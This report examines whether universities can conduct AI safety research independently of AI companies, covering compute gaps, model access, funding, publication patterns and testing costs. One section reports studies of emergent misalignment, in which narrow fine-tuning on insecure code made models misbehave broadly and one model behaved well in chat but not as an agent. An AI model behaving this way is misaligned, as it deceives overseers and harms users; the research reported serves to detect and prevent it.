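# Universities as an independent source of AI safety research and standards

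## What independence requires and who does AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is testing, in which researchers try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), score it on fixed sets of tasks (benchmarking), or check it against the risks of one field, such as medicine. Other researchers look for training methods and controls that make systems behave as intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants, describes technical safety research as work on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and excludes policy research. For universities, the term needs to include policy research, because test results are not binding until they are made into rules.

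Universities produced most of the early advances in AI, but companies now build the leading systems. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 51 notable machine-learning models from industry in 2023 and 15 from academia. A professor who wants to know whether a leading model is dangerous therefore has to deal with the firm that sells it, which controls the model, owns far more computers than the university, and may later hire the professor's students. Can universities stay independent of such firms while studying them and setting standards that companies and governments accept?

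A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or training effort, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. Compute is the processing power that training, running or testing a model takes. Researchers measure it in processors, processor-hours or money. The usual processor is the GPU, a chip that carries out many calculations in parallel.

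A safety standard is a stated test, threshold or practice that someone can use to check a developer's conduct or model. Developers already write rules for themselves. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "frontier AI safety frameworks", in which a company says what it will do if its systems reach thresholds it has set in advance. Other standards apply to the people who check. AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, lists the minimum access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about method that an outside evaluation needs.

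### Four kinds of organisation

Companies do a large share of AI safety research, and their customers and investors pay for it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents this exchange as a demonstration that rival developers can cooperate on safety. Company researchers can see a model's inner workings and its users' behaviour, but outsiders see little of what they find. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who develop safety benchmarks, reports that firms rely heavily on internal evaluations and rarely share them or open them to scrutiny.

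Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test models with public money. UK AISI also gives grants to outside researchers. Non-profits evaluate models too. One of them, METR in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete alone, and relies mainly on charitable donations. But charitable funding does not give an evaluator access to a company's models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluation typically happens when a developer opts in or commissions and pays for the work, and that the developer controls the terms either way.

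Universities are the fourth kind. Stanford HAI, for example, works on safety among other subjects and draws on university funds, research grants and gifts. In November 2026, seven of its research teams won a total of $3.5 million from a programme named after two donors, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee. Even at Stanford HAI, then, some of the money came from a technology fortune, though a donor who has already made a gift has much less control than one who pays a monthly allowance.

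### What an independent pole is

Independence means being able to choose questions, reach unwelcome findings and publish them without the consent of the party studied. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) adds two practical conditions for evaluators: they must be able to run and repeat their tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep assessing. An evaluator can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a group may be free to publish but rely on temporary computing credits, or it may own its machines but have a contract that forbids it to publish.

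A single independent laboratory can still be ignored. An independent pole is a body of researchers large and trusted enough for its judgements to count without a company's endorsement. Many Americans want something like this. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 56 per cent would entrust the development of AI guardrails to "independent subject matter experts". It is less clear whether they have professors in mind. University at Buffalo's *The Buffalo Statement for Public AI* (2026), which came from a summit of nearly 200 people on AI and the public good, says universities have a role in brokering trust but concedes that public trust in them has fallen.

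The usual terms for this kind of independence come from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991), he treated science as a "field", a space in which researchers compete for authority under their own rules. A field is autonomous when it judges work by its own criteria. In the most autonomous sciences, researchers' only real audience is their rivals, and their power depends only on how competent those rivals consider them. The opposite is heteronomy, where outside money or political power determines what counts as good work. Sapiro's *Rethinking the Concept of Autonomy for the Sociology of Symbolic Goods* explains that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that outside pressures never disappear but a strong field "refracts" them into questions of its own. Bourdieu also distinguished the authority that peers grant for solving problems from the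 authority that comes with a post or an institution's name. He thought the second contaminates the first more as autonomy declines.

AI safety research is some way from the autonomous end, because its readers include not only rival researchers but also the companies whose products it judges and the governments that may regulate them. Bourdieu also noticed that the heads of large scientific organisations tend to define proper research as research that needs large budgets, advanced equipment and many staff. The best-equipped AI laboratories could similarly persuade everyone that serious safety work requires a frontier model and thousands of GPUs, and universities would then lose their standing before anyone had read their results.

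### Five dependencies and one test

A university centre may depend on others for compute, model access, money, careers and protection.

Compute can come from the university's own machines, from a public programme or from a company's donated credits. Stanford HAI put the compute gap between companies and universities at more than a thousandfold in 2024, so few centres can do without outside help. A developer can refuse researchers access to its model unless the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its learned parameters. For other models, most researchers have black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access, which also lets them examine the parameters and internal activity, is much harder to get.

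Research funding has shifted towards industry for decades. *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research* (Varma, 2026) cites figures from the US science statistics agency showing that federally funded research in the United States fell from 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 0.63 per cent in 2022. Varma argues that company funding steers science by reward rather than by prohibition. Mathematicians share this worry, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls for public laboratories that are "administratively and financially independent from industry". This is stricter than financial independence alone, because a company can hold a board seat without providing any funding.

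The prospect of a job in industry can weaken an individual researcher's independence. Stanford HAI reports that new AI doctorates in the United States were as likely to enter academia as industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70 per cent went to companies. The same brief gives the average salary of a computer science professor as $113,000, compared with $335,000 for a research scientist at a firm such as Meta. A doctoral student who hopes to join a company soon has a reason to evaluate its model leniently, even if nobody asks them to.

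Finally, researchers depend on their host university and the government above it, which can shield them from outside pressure or pass it on. Varma recounts a Guardian investigation into Sheffield Hallam University, which reportedly halted a major human-rights project after pressure linked to the Chinese authorities. No AI company was involved, but an AI safety centre could have its work halted in the same way, even if it had its own computers and a large endowment. Sapiro points out that French professors are civil servants, but the state lets their peers evaluate them instead of their superiors. She follows the sociologist Eliot Freidson in treating such protections as privileges a profession can lose.

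A centre can test all five by asking which of its studies would stop if one supplier withdrew. It lists its current studies, what each one uses and who provides it, then strikes out the suppliers one at a time. Adan and colleagues apply a similar test. They count resources as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls them for the funded period and no provider can take them back at will. A philanthropic grant passes this test, while credits from a cloud or model provider pass only in part. They rated twelve African evaluation projects this way, and five of them show the range of ratings.

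| Project | What the work ran on | Who could cut it off | Independence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, speech recognition, Uganda | GPUs paid for from a Hewlett Foundation grant | No provider at will | High |
| SAfriSenti, language data, two Johannesburg universities | University hardware, plus Google and Amazon cloud machines | Google or Amazon, for the cloud share | High |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM, South Africa | Eight GPUs on free Microsoft credits | Microsoft | Partial |
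| Masakhane's Uhura benchmark | OpenAI and Anthropic models, with free OpenAI credits | OpenAI or Anthropic | Partial |
| Kenya's AI safety institute, 2025 joint test | Model runs by the institutes leading the test | The lead institutes | Minimal |

Among the twelve projects, independence was never rated above "partial" when evaluators controlled a study's design but not what it ran on. Adan and colleagues caution that the sample is small and that some of the link is true by construction, because their definition of independence already included the ability to run and repeat tests. The two highly rated projects were also small. Sunbird's main study used about 20 GPU-hours, and SAfriSenti relied on volunteer annotators. These projects show that a small group can control its own work, but not that it could test a frontier model.

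The withdrawal test also misses studies that nobody dared to start, because it only finds studies that would stop. For careers and host protection, the studies never started may be the larger loss.

### Who should do the work

John Etchemendy, James Landay and Fei-Fei Li, the directors of Stanford HAI, and Christopher Manning, an associate director, argue in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) that universities do not exist to serve shareholders and can put openness and reproducibility first. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of papers. Tenure, a permanent appointment, strengthens the case for universities because it lets professors publish unwelcome results without losing their jobs. Peer review also strengthens it, by exposing those results to people with every reason to find faults. *Research Integrity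 and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls universities the "obvious hosts" for publicly accountable evaluation of the models that scientists use.

The Stanford directors have a stake in this conclusion, and they admit that the main difficulty is universities' lack of compute, data and software engineers. Their remedy includes industry partners. Universities' track record is also in question. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected a prejudice within the AI safety community, which holds that much of the good work has come from outside traditional academia.

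People who prefer government institutes cite their permanence. None of the twelve African projects documented having all three of dedicated compute, a permanent team and a mandate of several years, and university projects elsewhere also often end when their grants do. A state can supply all three, but it can also change its policy. For example, the American institute co-led the first international joint test in November 2024 but took no part in the third, in July 2025.

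Kalkar and colleagues would give the task to specialist auditors. They want licensed verification bodies, an oversight body to decide who qualifies, and a funding system that separates the payer from the evaluator. They would consider candidates ranging from established firms to individual consultants. Most of them work for evaluation organisations themselves, but their account of who controls testing today does not depend on that. Their proposal is weakest on method. By their own account, the science of evaluation is still immature, and American bills on the subject draw on academic guidance, among other sources, because there are no settled standards. Someone would need to develop the tests that auditors apply, and universities could do that without a licence.

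Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds that useful safety work needs close partnership with companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their laboratories, with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. The practical argument for partnership is that outsiders lack access and data. None of the African projects documented access to unreleased models or to the internals of proprietary ones, so their evidence came after the developer had decided to release. Companies also hold data on how people use their systems, which no outsider can reconstruct.

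Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the embedded evaluators' findings have already begun. The arrangement does badly on the withdrawal test, because every embedded study stops if the company ends the arrangement. Defenders of partnership can reasonably reply that, for unreleased models, a study that may be interrupted is worth more than one that could never begin. This argument is much weaker for open-weight models, because a centre that has downloaded one and has the hardware to run it can keep studying it whatever the developer later decides.

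## Choosing research that universities can do

A centre must choose its research questions before it can work out how much compute and model access it needs. It gains little by repeating work that companies do with better equipment, so a sensible start is to look at what companies and universities publish.

### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). It covers 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so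 the collection also includes papers and research posts from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites.

To find the safety papers, they searched titles and abstracts for about two dozen words, such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", which roughly halved the set. A language model then checked the remaining papers and rejected about two-thirds of them. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. A language model sorted each into one of eight topics.

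Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. After this adjustment the universities had 438 safety papers and the companies 255. Safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' output and 12 per cent of the universities'.

Company papers drew far more citations than university papers. Across all generative AI research, the companies' 1,527 adjusted papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78, while the universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858, an average of 22. On safety alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The gap remained after Strauss and colleagues allowed for differences in topic. They estimated that a company paper had up to a 9 per cent chance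 of ranking among the most-cited 1 per cent, compared with at most 1 or 2 per cent for a university paper.

The companies concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as people intend) and on testing, most of it before release. By the end of the period, only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. Neither group published much about what happens once people use a model. Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers, including those outside safety, for eight deployment risks and settings, and found them in 6 per cent of university papers and 4 per cent of company papers.

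| Risk or setting | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, audits and testing standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Even these numbers overstate the amount of safety research, because only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the finance papers concerned safety. No paper covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships that people form with them. Only four dealt with moderation and filtering systems, which block harmful content in finished products.

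Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a school of thought about catastrophic risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They think this outlook spread from companies to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They cannot test either explanation with their data. A university centre should still take the second seriously, because researchers can adopt a company's agenda without taking its money.

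### What a count of papers leaves out

A company can study a risk and publish nothing about it. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may have held papers back for competitive reasons. Their count also excludes system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, which describe some of the companies' safety tests. The 4 per cent figure therefore measures what companies publish as research, and is weak evidence of what they know.

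The data also have smaller gaps. The database lacked the full record of an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, so they probably understate the companies' lead in citations. A keyword search also misses papers that describe a problem in other words. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), a later peer-reviewed version, uses the same 1,178 papers, so its data still end in March 2025.

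Counting papers also gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which counts what three companies published, names this as its biggest flaw.

Newer counts do not show how safety research is divided between universities and companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. The share about AI safety rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. The study also checked papers against a list of safety organisations and funders, and only 150 of the 954 safety papers it could check for 2026 had a link to any of them. Most of the growth is therefore coming from researchers outside the established safety organisations. Many of them presumably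 work at universities, but the study did not sort papers by sector.

Much depends on how a company paper is defined. Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107 of the safety papers and led 42. The same problem affects AI research in general. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted 33,061 AI preprints from 2024 and found 15,027 with only academic authors, 1,902 with only industry authors and 6,412 with both. The affiliations of the other 9,720 were unclear. Mixed papers outnumbered industry-only papers by more than three to one.

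*What holds AI safety together?* mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that universities were at the centre of the network and company laboratories were surprisingly insular. A small group of people with several affiliations connected the universities to the laboratories. The sample is small, and its compilers were still asking readers to check it.

### Whether company money brings influence

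If company papers get more attention, a centre may wonder whether it needs company funding to get its work noticed. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data up to 2022. They identified funders from the acknowledgements in Scopus, a bibliographic database. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, is missing because Scopus did not match it. The sample covers all of AI, so the results are not specific to safety research.

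Companies funded 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funder.

Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers achieved high impact, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages are misleading because the method favours small groups. Each is a group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, and an h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while a paper with public or non-profit funding needed 893.

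Their new measure, the Citation Preference Ratio, compares the citations a group of papers receives with the number it would receive if citations simply followed the number of papers:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations to the group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

A group's citation ratio is its share of citations divided by its share of papers. If companies funded 10 per cent of papers and those papers drew 15 per cent of citations, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that researchers cite the group's papers more than their number would predict. The ratio for company-funded papers passed 1 in 2021. Papers with no recorded funder had a higher ratio than company-funded ones until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their median of 10 citations. A few heavily cited papers can raise a group's total, so the medians are safer evidence.

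The evidence for insularity is weak. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers at a rate 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups. The other two groups cited papers from their own group at rates further above average.

None of this shows that company money makes a paper influential. Companies may choose to support well-known groups working on popular topics, whose papers would have been cited anyway. Some company papers introduce tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software, that thousands of later papers use and cite. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding explains 13.3 per cent of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is just under 2 per cent.

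A fair test of whether company funding increases readership would compare similar applicants who did and did not win company money. It would also need to count in-kind support, which authors do not always acknowledge. Until someone runs such a test, a centre has no good reason to think that refusing company money would reduce its readership.

### What each kind of research needs

A centre can choose research more safely by asking what a study needs and who could withhold it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes a range of computing research, from theory and small-team software to experiments that need special hardware, large datasets and technical staff. AI safety research covers the same range.

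| Research | Main needs | Can a university do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and evaluation methods | Researchers' time, a little compute | Yes |
| Experiments on open-weight models | A downloaded model and GPUs to run it | Yes, if the model fits its hardware |
| Studies of deployed systems and users | A public product, volunteers, ethics review; company logs for some questions | In part |
| Tests of unreleased models | The developer's permission | No |
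| Large training runs | Very large amounts of compute, data and engineering | Only well below the frontier |

Theory and test design mostly take people's time, and much work remains in both. Strauss and colleagues point out that benchmarks draw on failures researchers already know about, and that the questions will almost certainly be in the next model's training data. A method that avoided these problems would help companies, auditors and governments, and no supplier could withdraw it. Its inventors would still have to try it on real models, but open-weight models would often be enough.

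Some of these subjects also have few papers at the main conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2019 to 2026 count, 26 were about policy and governance and nine were about control, which means limiting the harm an untrustworthy system can do. These subjects may be less neglected than the count suggests, because much safety work appears in workshops, reports and blog posts that it did not cover.

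Open-weight models suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it needs white-box access, which anyone who downloads a model has. Interpretability was the largest topic in the same count, with 657 papers. But the download rarely includes everything. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so outsiders can often examine what a model has learned without being able to retrace how it learned it. Results from a small open-weight model may also not hold for a frontier model, and a centre needs to say so when it publishes.

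Universities have an advantage in research on users. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* said that non-profits and companies lack formal ethics review, which hinders high-risk studies with human participants. A policy manager at one non-profit deals with this by funding student fellowships at universities. A university can recruit volunteers, watch them use a public chatbot and publish the results, but it cannot see what the chatbot's other users are doing.

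A centre needs the developer's consent to study unreleased models, whatever its budget. It also should not plan to train its own rival to the leading systems. The AI Index attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, one to academia and five to collaborations between the two. The definition of "notable" somewhat favours companies. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) explains that a model can qualify by having more than a million monthly users or by costing more than $1 million to train. But a model can also qualify by being highly cited or by improving on the state of the art, and universities still produced only one on their own. The typical academic in a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite could use about four GPUs at a time.

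Universities can train small models from scratch. This is worth doing to study how training data affects behaviour, because the researchers control all the data.

### An influential finding made with modest means

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that behaved well and trained them further on examples of insecure computer code. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named "emergent misalignment". It matters for safety because a developer could cause it by accident with a narrow set of bad training examples.

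The team was only partly academic, combining Truthful AI, a non-profit, with researchers at several universities and elsewhere. They altered OpenAI's GPT-4o through the company's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a finished model further, and found the effect in open-weight models as well. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to build a model. OpenAI could have stopped the GPT-4o experiments by closing the service, but it could not have stopped the experiments on open-weight models.

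OpenAI responded with its own research, published in June 2025 as a summary for general readers, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), and a technical paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which credits Betley and colleagues with the discovery. OpenAI's researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the harmful training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features people can interpret. Several features that grew stronger corresponded to villainous characters, and one "toxic persona" had an especially large effect. Strengthening such features worsened the model's behaviour, and weakening them improved it. A little further training on harmless examples could reverse the damage. Activity in the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed the problem before ordinary tests had caught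 any bad behaviour.

According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment under realistic conditions in 2025. Standard safety training made their model behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model carried out tasks as an agent. OpenAI returned to the subject in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, and later studied whether training a model to behave well in one field, such as health, makes it behave better in others.

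*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) is evidence that outsiders can explain such an effect, as well as spot it, without a company's help. It reports the same kind of internal analysis on four open-weight models, and again individual features could raise or lower the misbehaviour. The researchers traced these features to web documents about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the text therefore seems to matter as well as the subject. The researchers had to search a substitute for the models' original training data, which leaves some doubt about where the features came from.

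One success does not show how often a small team will manage this, and many similar projects must have found nothing. A centre can still copy the design. Betley and colleagues looked for a surprising behaviour that a cheap experiment could expose, and showed it in models that others could download and test.

### A question that needs a company's data

University researchers cannot answer some questions, however well they design their studies. These include how many people become dependent on a chatbot and whether particular changes to the product make dependence more likely. Families have sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, alleging that its products are addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

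A university could follow volunteers for several months to find out whether heavy use can make people dependent, but not how common this is, because the people who volunteer may differ from the people who come to harm. Measuring that takes records of real conversations over time, matched to the product version each person was using, and only the company has them. Strauss and colleagues note that outside researchers have had to rely on incidents reported in the press and limited sets of chat logs. Anthropic has built a tool, Clio, for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, but it covers Anthropic's own app and omits the businesses that build on its models.

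Strauss and colleagues propose requiring companies to open some of these records, much as financial firms report their trades. Verified academics would receive limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. A university could then study dependence among real users without asking the company's permission. For now, a centre that builds its main programme on usage data lets the company veto that programme, so the volunteer study is the better one to start with.

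## Estimating how much computing power a study needs

Once a centre has a list of questions, it can estimate the compute each one needs and compare the total with what it has. Both training and testing can be expensive, and a single round of tests on a frontier model can now cost more than training a small model.

### What academics have had to work with

Stanford HAI takes its figures for academic GPUs from the same survey as Allen and Taufer. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academic AI researchers in April 2024 what hardware they could use for a single project. The survey circulated for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and received 50 replies from 35 institutions. About 60 per cent of the respondents were doctoral students.

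The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10 per cent had access to the H100, then the newest data-centre GPU, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. On a scale of 1 to 5, 66 per cent rated their access 3 or lower, meaning they could not run some experiments they wanted to. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones.

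An earlier survey was larger but also included company staff. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 natural language processing researchers. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 62 per cent had fewer than eight, while 15 people had 86 per cent of all the GPUs reported. Of all 312 researchers, 57 per cent had been unable in the previous year to run an experiment important to one of their projects.

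With fifty replies from a random sample, the true share with no cloud budget could lie anywhere between about 73 and 92 per cent. The uncertainty here is greater because people chose whether to respond, and those short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer. The 2021 survey has the same weakness.

GPU counts also leave out much of what determines whether a study can run. One respondent to the 2024 survey sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU, and another said that waits grew much longer before deadlines. In that survey, 41 per cent could not link several machines, so they could not, for example, use two eight-GPU machines as one with sixteen. Neither survey counted the engineers who keep such machines running.

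### The gap with companies

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, used published work to measure the gap in computing power between universities and companies. They examined 650 notable models and classed as large those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with only company authors built 81 per cent. They excluded models that counted as notable only because many people used them, since including these would have favoured companies.

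The researchers also looked at hardware reported in papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with company authors used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30 per cent of them had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academics. It is unclear how many papers these figures are based on. A caption mentions 2,333 papers, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, and the researchers could work out the training compute of only 109 models in that sample.

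Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between companies and universities in the number of GPUs per researcher. Both results can be true, because a few company groups had enormous resources while many company researchers had no more than a professor. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no strong link between compute and whether a team was academic or industrial. The gap still matters to a safety centre, because the few companies with enormous resources are the ones that build frontier models.

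Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap in computing power between universities and industry to a lack of engineers as well as money. Large GPU clusters fail often and need specialists to divide work among the GPUs, whereas doctoral research usually involves one person or a small team. They add that part of the gap reflects choice, because academics study a wider range of subjects, many of which need little compute.

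Both studies are now out of date. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey for GPU counts, which suggests that nobody has published a better one. They also report that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months. If that rate held from April 2024 to November 2026, training compute grew about seventyfold, and a university would have needed the same growth in its own compute to keep up.

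### Differences among universities

A national average is a poor guide to the computing power of any one university. According to Stanford HAI, Harvard announced a purchase of 384 H100s in 2023, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced 600 and Princeton 300. Meta announced 350,000 in the same week as Princeton. Switzerland has a national centre with more than 10,000 GPUs for its academics. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no computing cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs.

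Allen and Taufer show that research spending is becoming more concentrated too. Among 57 American computing departments, annual spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while at the 25th percentile it hardly changed. Shared national computing systems have not offset this gap. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Newer programmes such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers compute, data and models, could repeat the pattern.

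Other countries have similar divisions. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found computing clusters at 55 of 64 universities but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences. Ten of the 87 clusters were open only to particular research groups, and twelve required outsiders to submit a proposal for peer review. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that a few institutions hold most of the GPUs.

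A new centre should therefore check what computing resources its university has before it sets a budget. It needs to know how many GPUs one project can use at once and for how long, how much memory each GPU has, how long the queue gets before a conference deadline, and who repairs the machines.

### Working out a training run

Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out how long academics would need to train known models on their own hardware. One was Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model whose developers published their training data and settings. A GPU-day is one GPU working for one day.

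| Training run for Pythia-1B | GPUs | Days | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 3 | 192 |
| A100 GPUs, default settings | 4 | 41 | 164 |
| A100 GPUs, optimised | 4 | 18 | 72 |

The paper describes the result as a threefold saving, though 192 divided by 72 is closer to 2.7. Optimisation accounts for 92 of the 120 GPU-days saved. The other 28 are the difference between the original run and a default run on four A100s.

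Some of the optimisations, such as compiling the model into code suited to the GPU, have no drawback for the user. Others save memory but add work. The GPU can discard intermediate results and recompute them later, or several GPUs can each store part of the model instead of a full copy. The extra work would by itself slow training, but the freed memory lets each GPU process more examples at once, which can more than make up for the lost time. Khandelwal and colleagues tried up to 22 combinations for each model and set of GPUs. The best was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median, so a centre that guesses its settings could easily double its bill. The search takes only a few hours.

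Nobody trained the model for 18 days. The researchers timed a few training steps on random data and multiplied up to the full 143,000 steps. A centre can check the answer with a formula:

Days = total operations ÷ (GPUs × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

The paper estimates that training Pythia-1B takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations and gives the peak speed of an A100 as 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Four A100s running constantly at that speed would take 17.7 days. The projected 18 days therefore assumes almost perfect efficiency, which the paper elsewhere calls unrealistic. Either the approximate operation count is too high or the projection is too low. At half the peak speed, the run would take about 35 days, or 142 GPU-days. A cautious centre would treat 72 GPU-days as the minimum and plan for up to 164.

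A safety experiment rarely consists of one run. To learn whether some harmful text in the training data changes a model's behaviour, researchers need to train the model with and without the text and repeat each version, because results vary by chance. Two versions with three repeats each would take 108 days on four A100s, even at the optimistic speed.

At September 2024 prices, a machine with four A100s cost about $85,000. Two H100s cost $60,000 and would have done the same job slightly faster, while two gaming GPUs cost about $4,000 but would have taken 109 days. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of one run at $600 to $800 on eight-GPU machines, but this covers only hardware and assumes that the machine is in constant use for five years. Renting was much more expensive, at about $650,000 to reserve eight A100s from Amazon for five years, compared with less than $200,000 to buy them.

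The number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute unless the amount of data is also known. OLMo-1B is about the same size as Pythia-1B, but its developers trained it on ten times as much text, which takes about ten times the compute. Training Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the study, would take about a month on eight H100s.

Fine-tuning a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, took 1,000 GPUs for a day. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned its large version for a standard language task in about seven minutes on one gaming GPU. Larger models take longer, but most centres can afford a fine-tuning study of the kind that exposed emergent misalignment.

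### What testing costs

Testing has become expensive because researchers now test agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. An agent repairing a program reads files, runs commands and revises its work when something fails, and the tester pays for every step. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and a team developing an agent may need dozens of passes. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks.

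The research organisation Epoch AI provides an unusually clear example. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it. One model's run can therefore cost up to:

68 × $300 = $20,400

Testing all five models in the first round could cost $102,000 at that limit. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68, and it solved two.

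The whole Astra run cost about $37,000, though the paper gives roughly $20,000. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated spending using an older model's prices, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by excluding a third solution that had cost $405.

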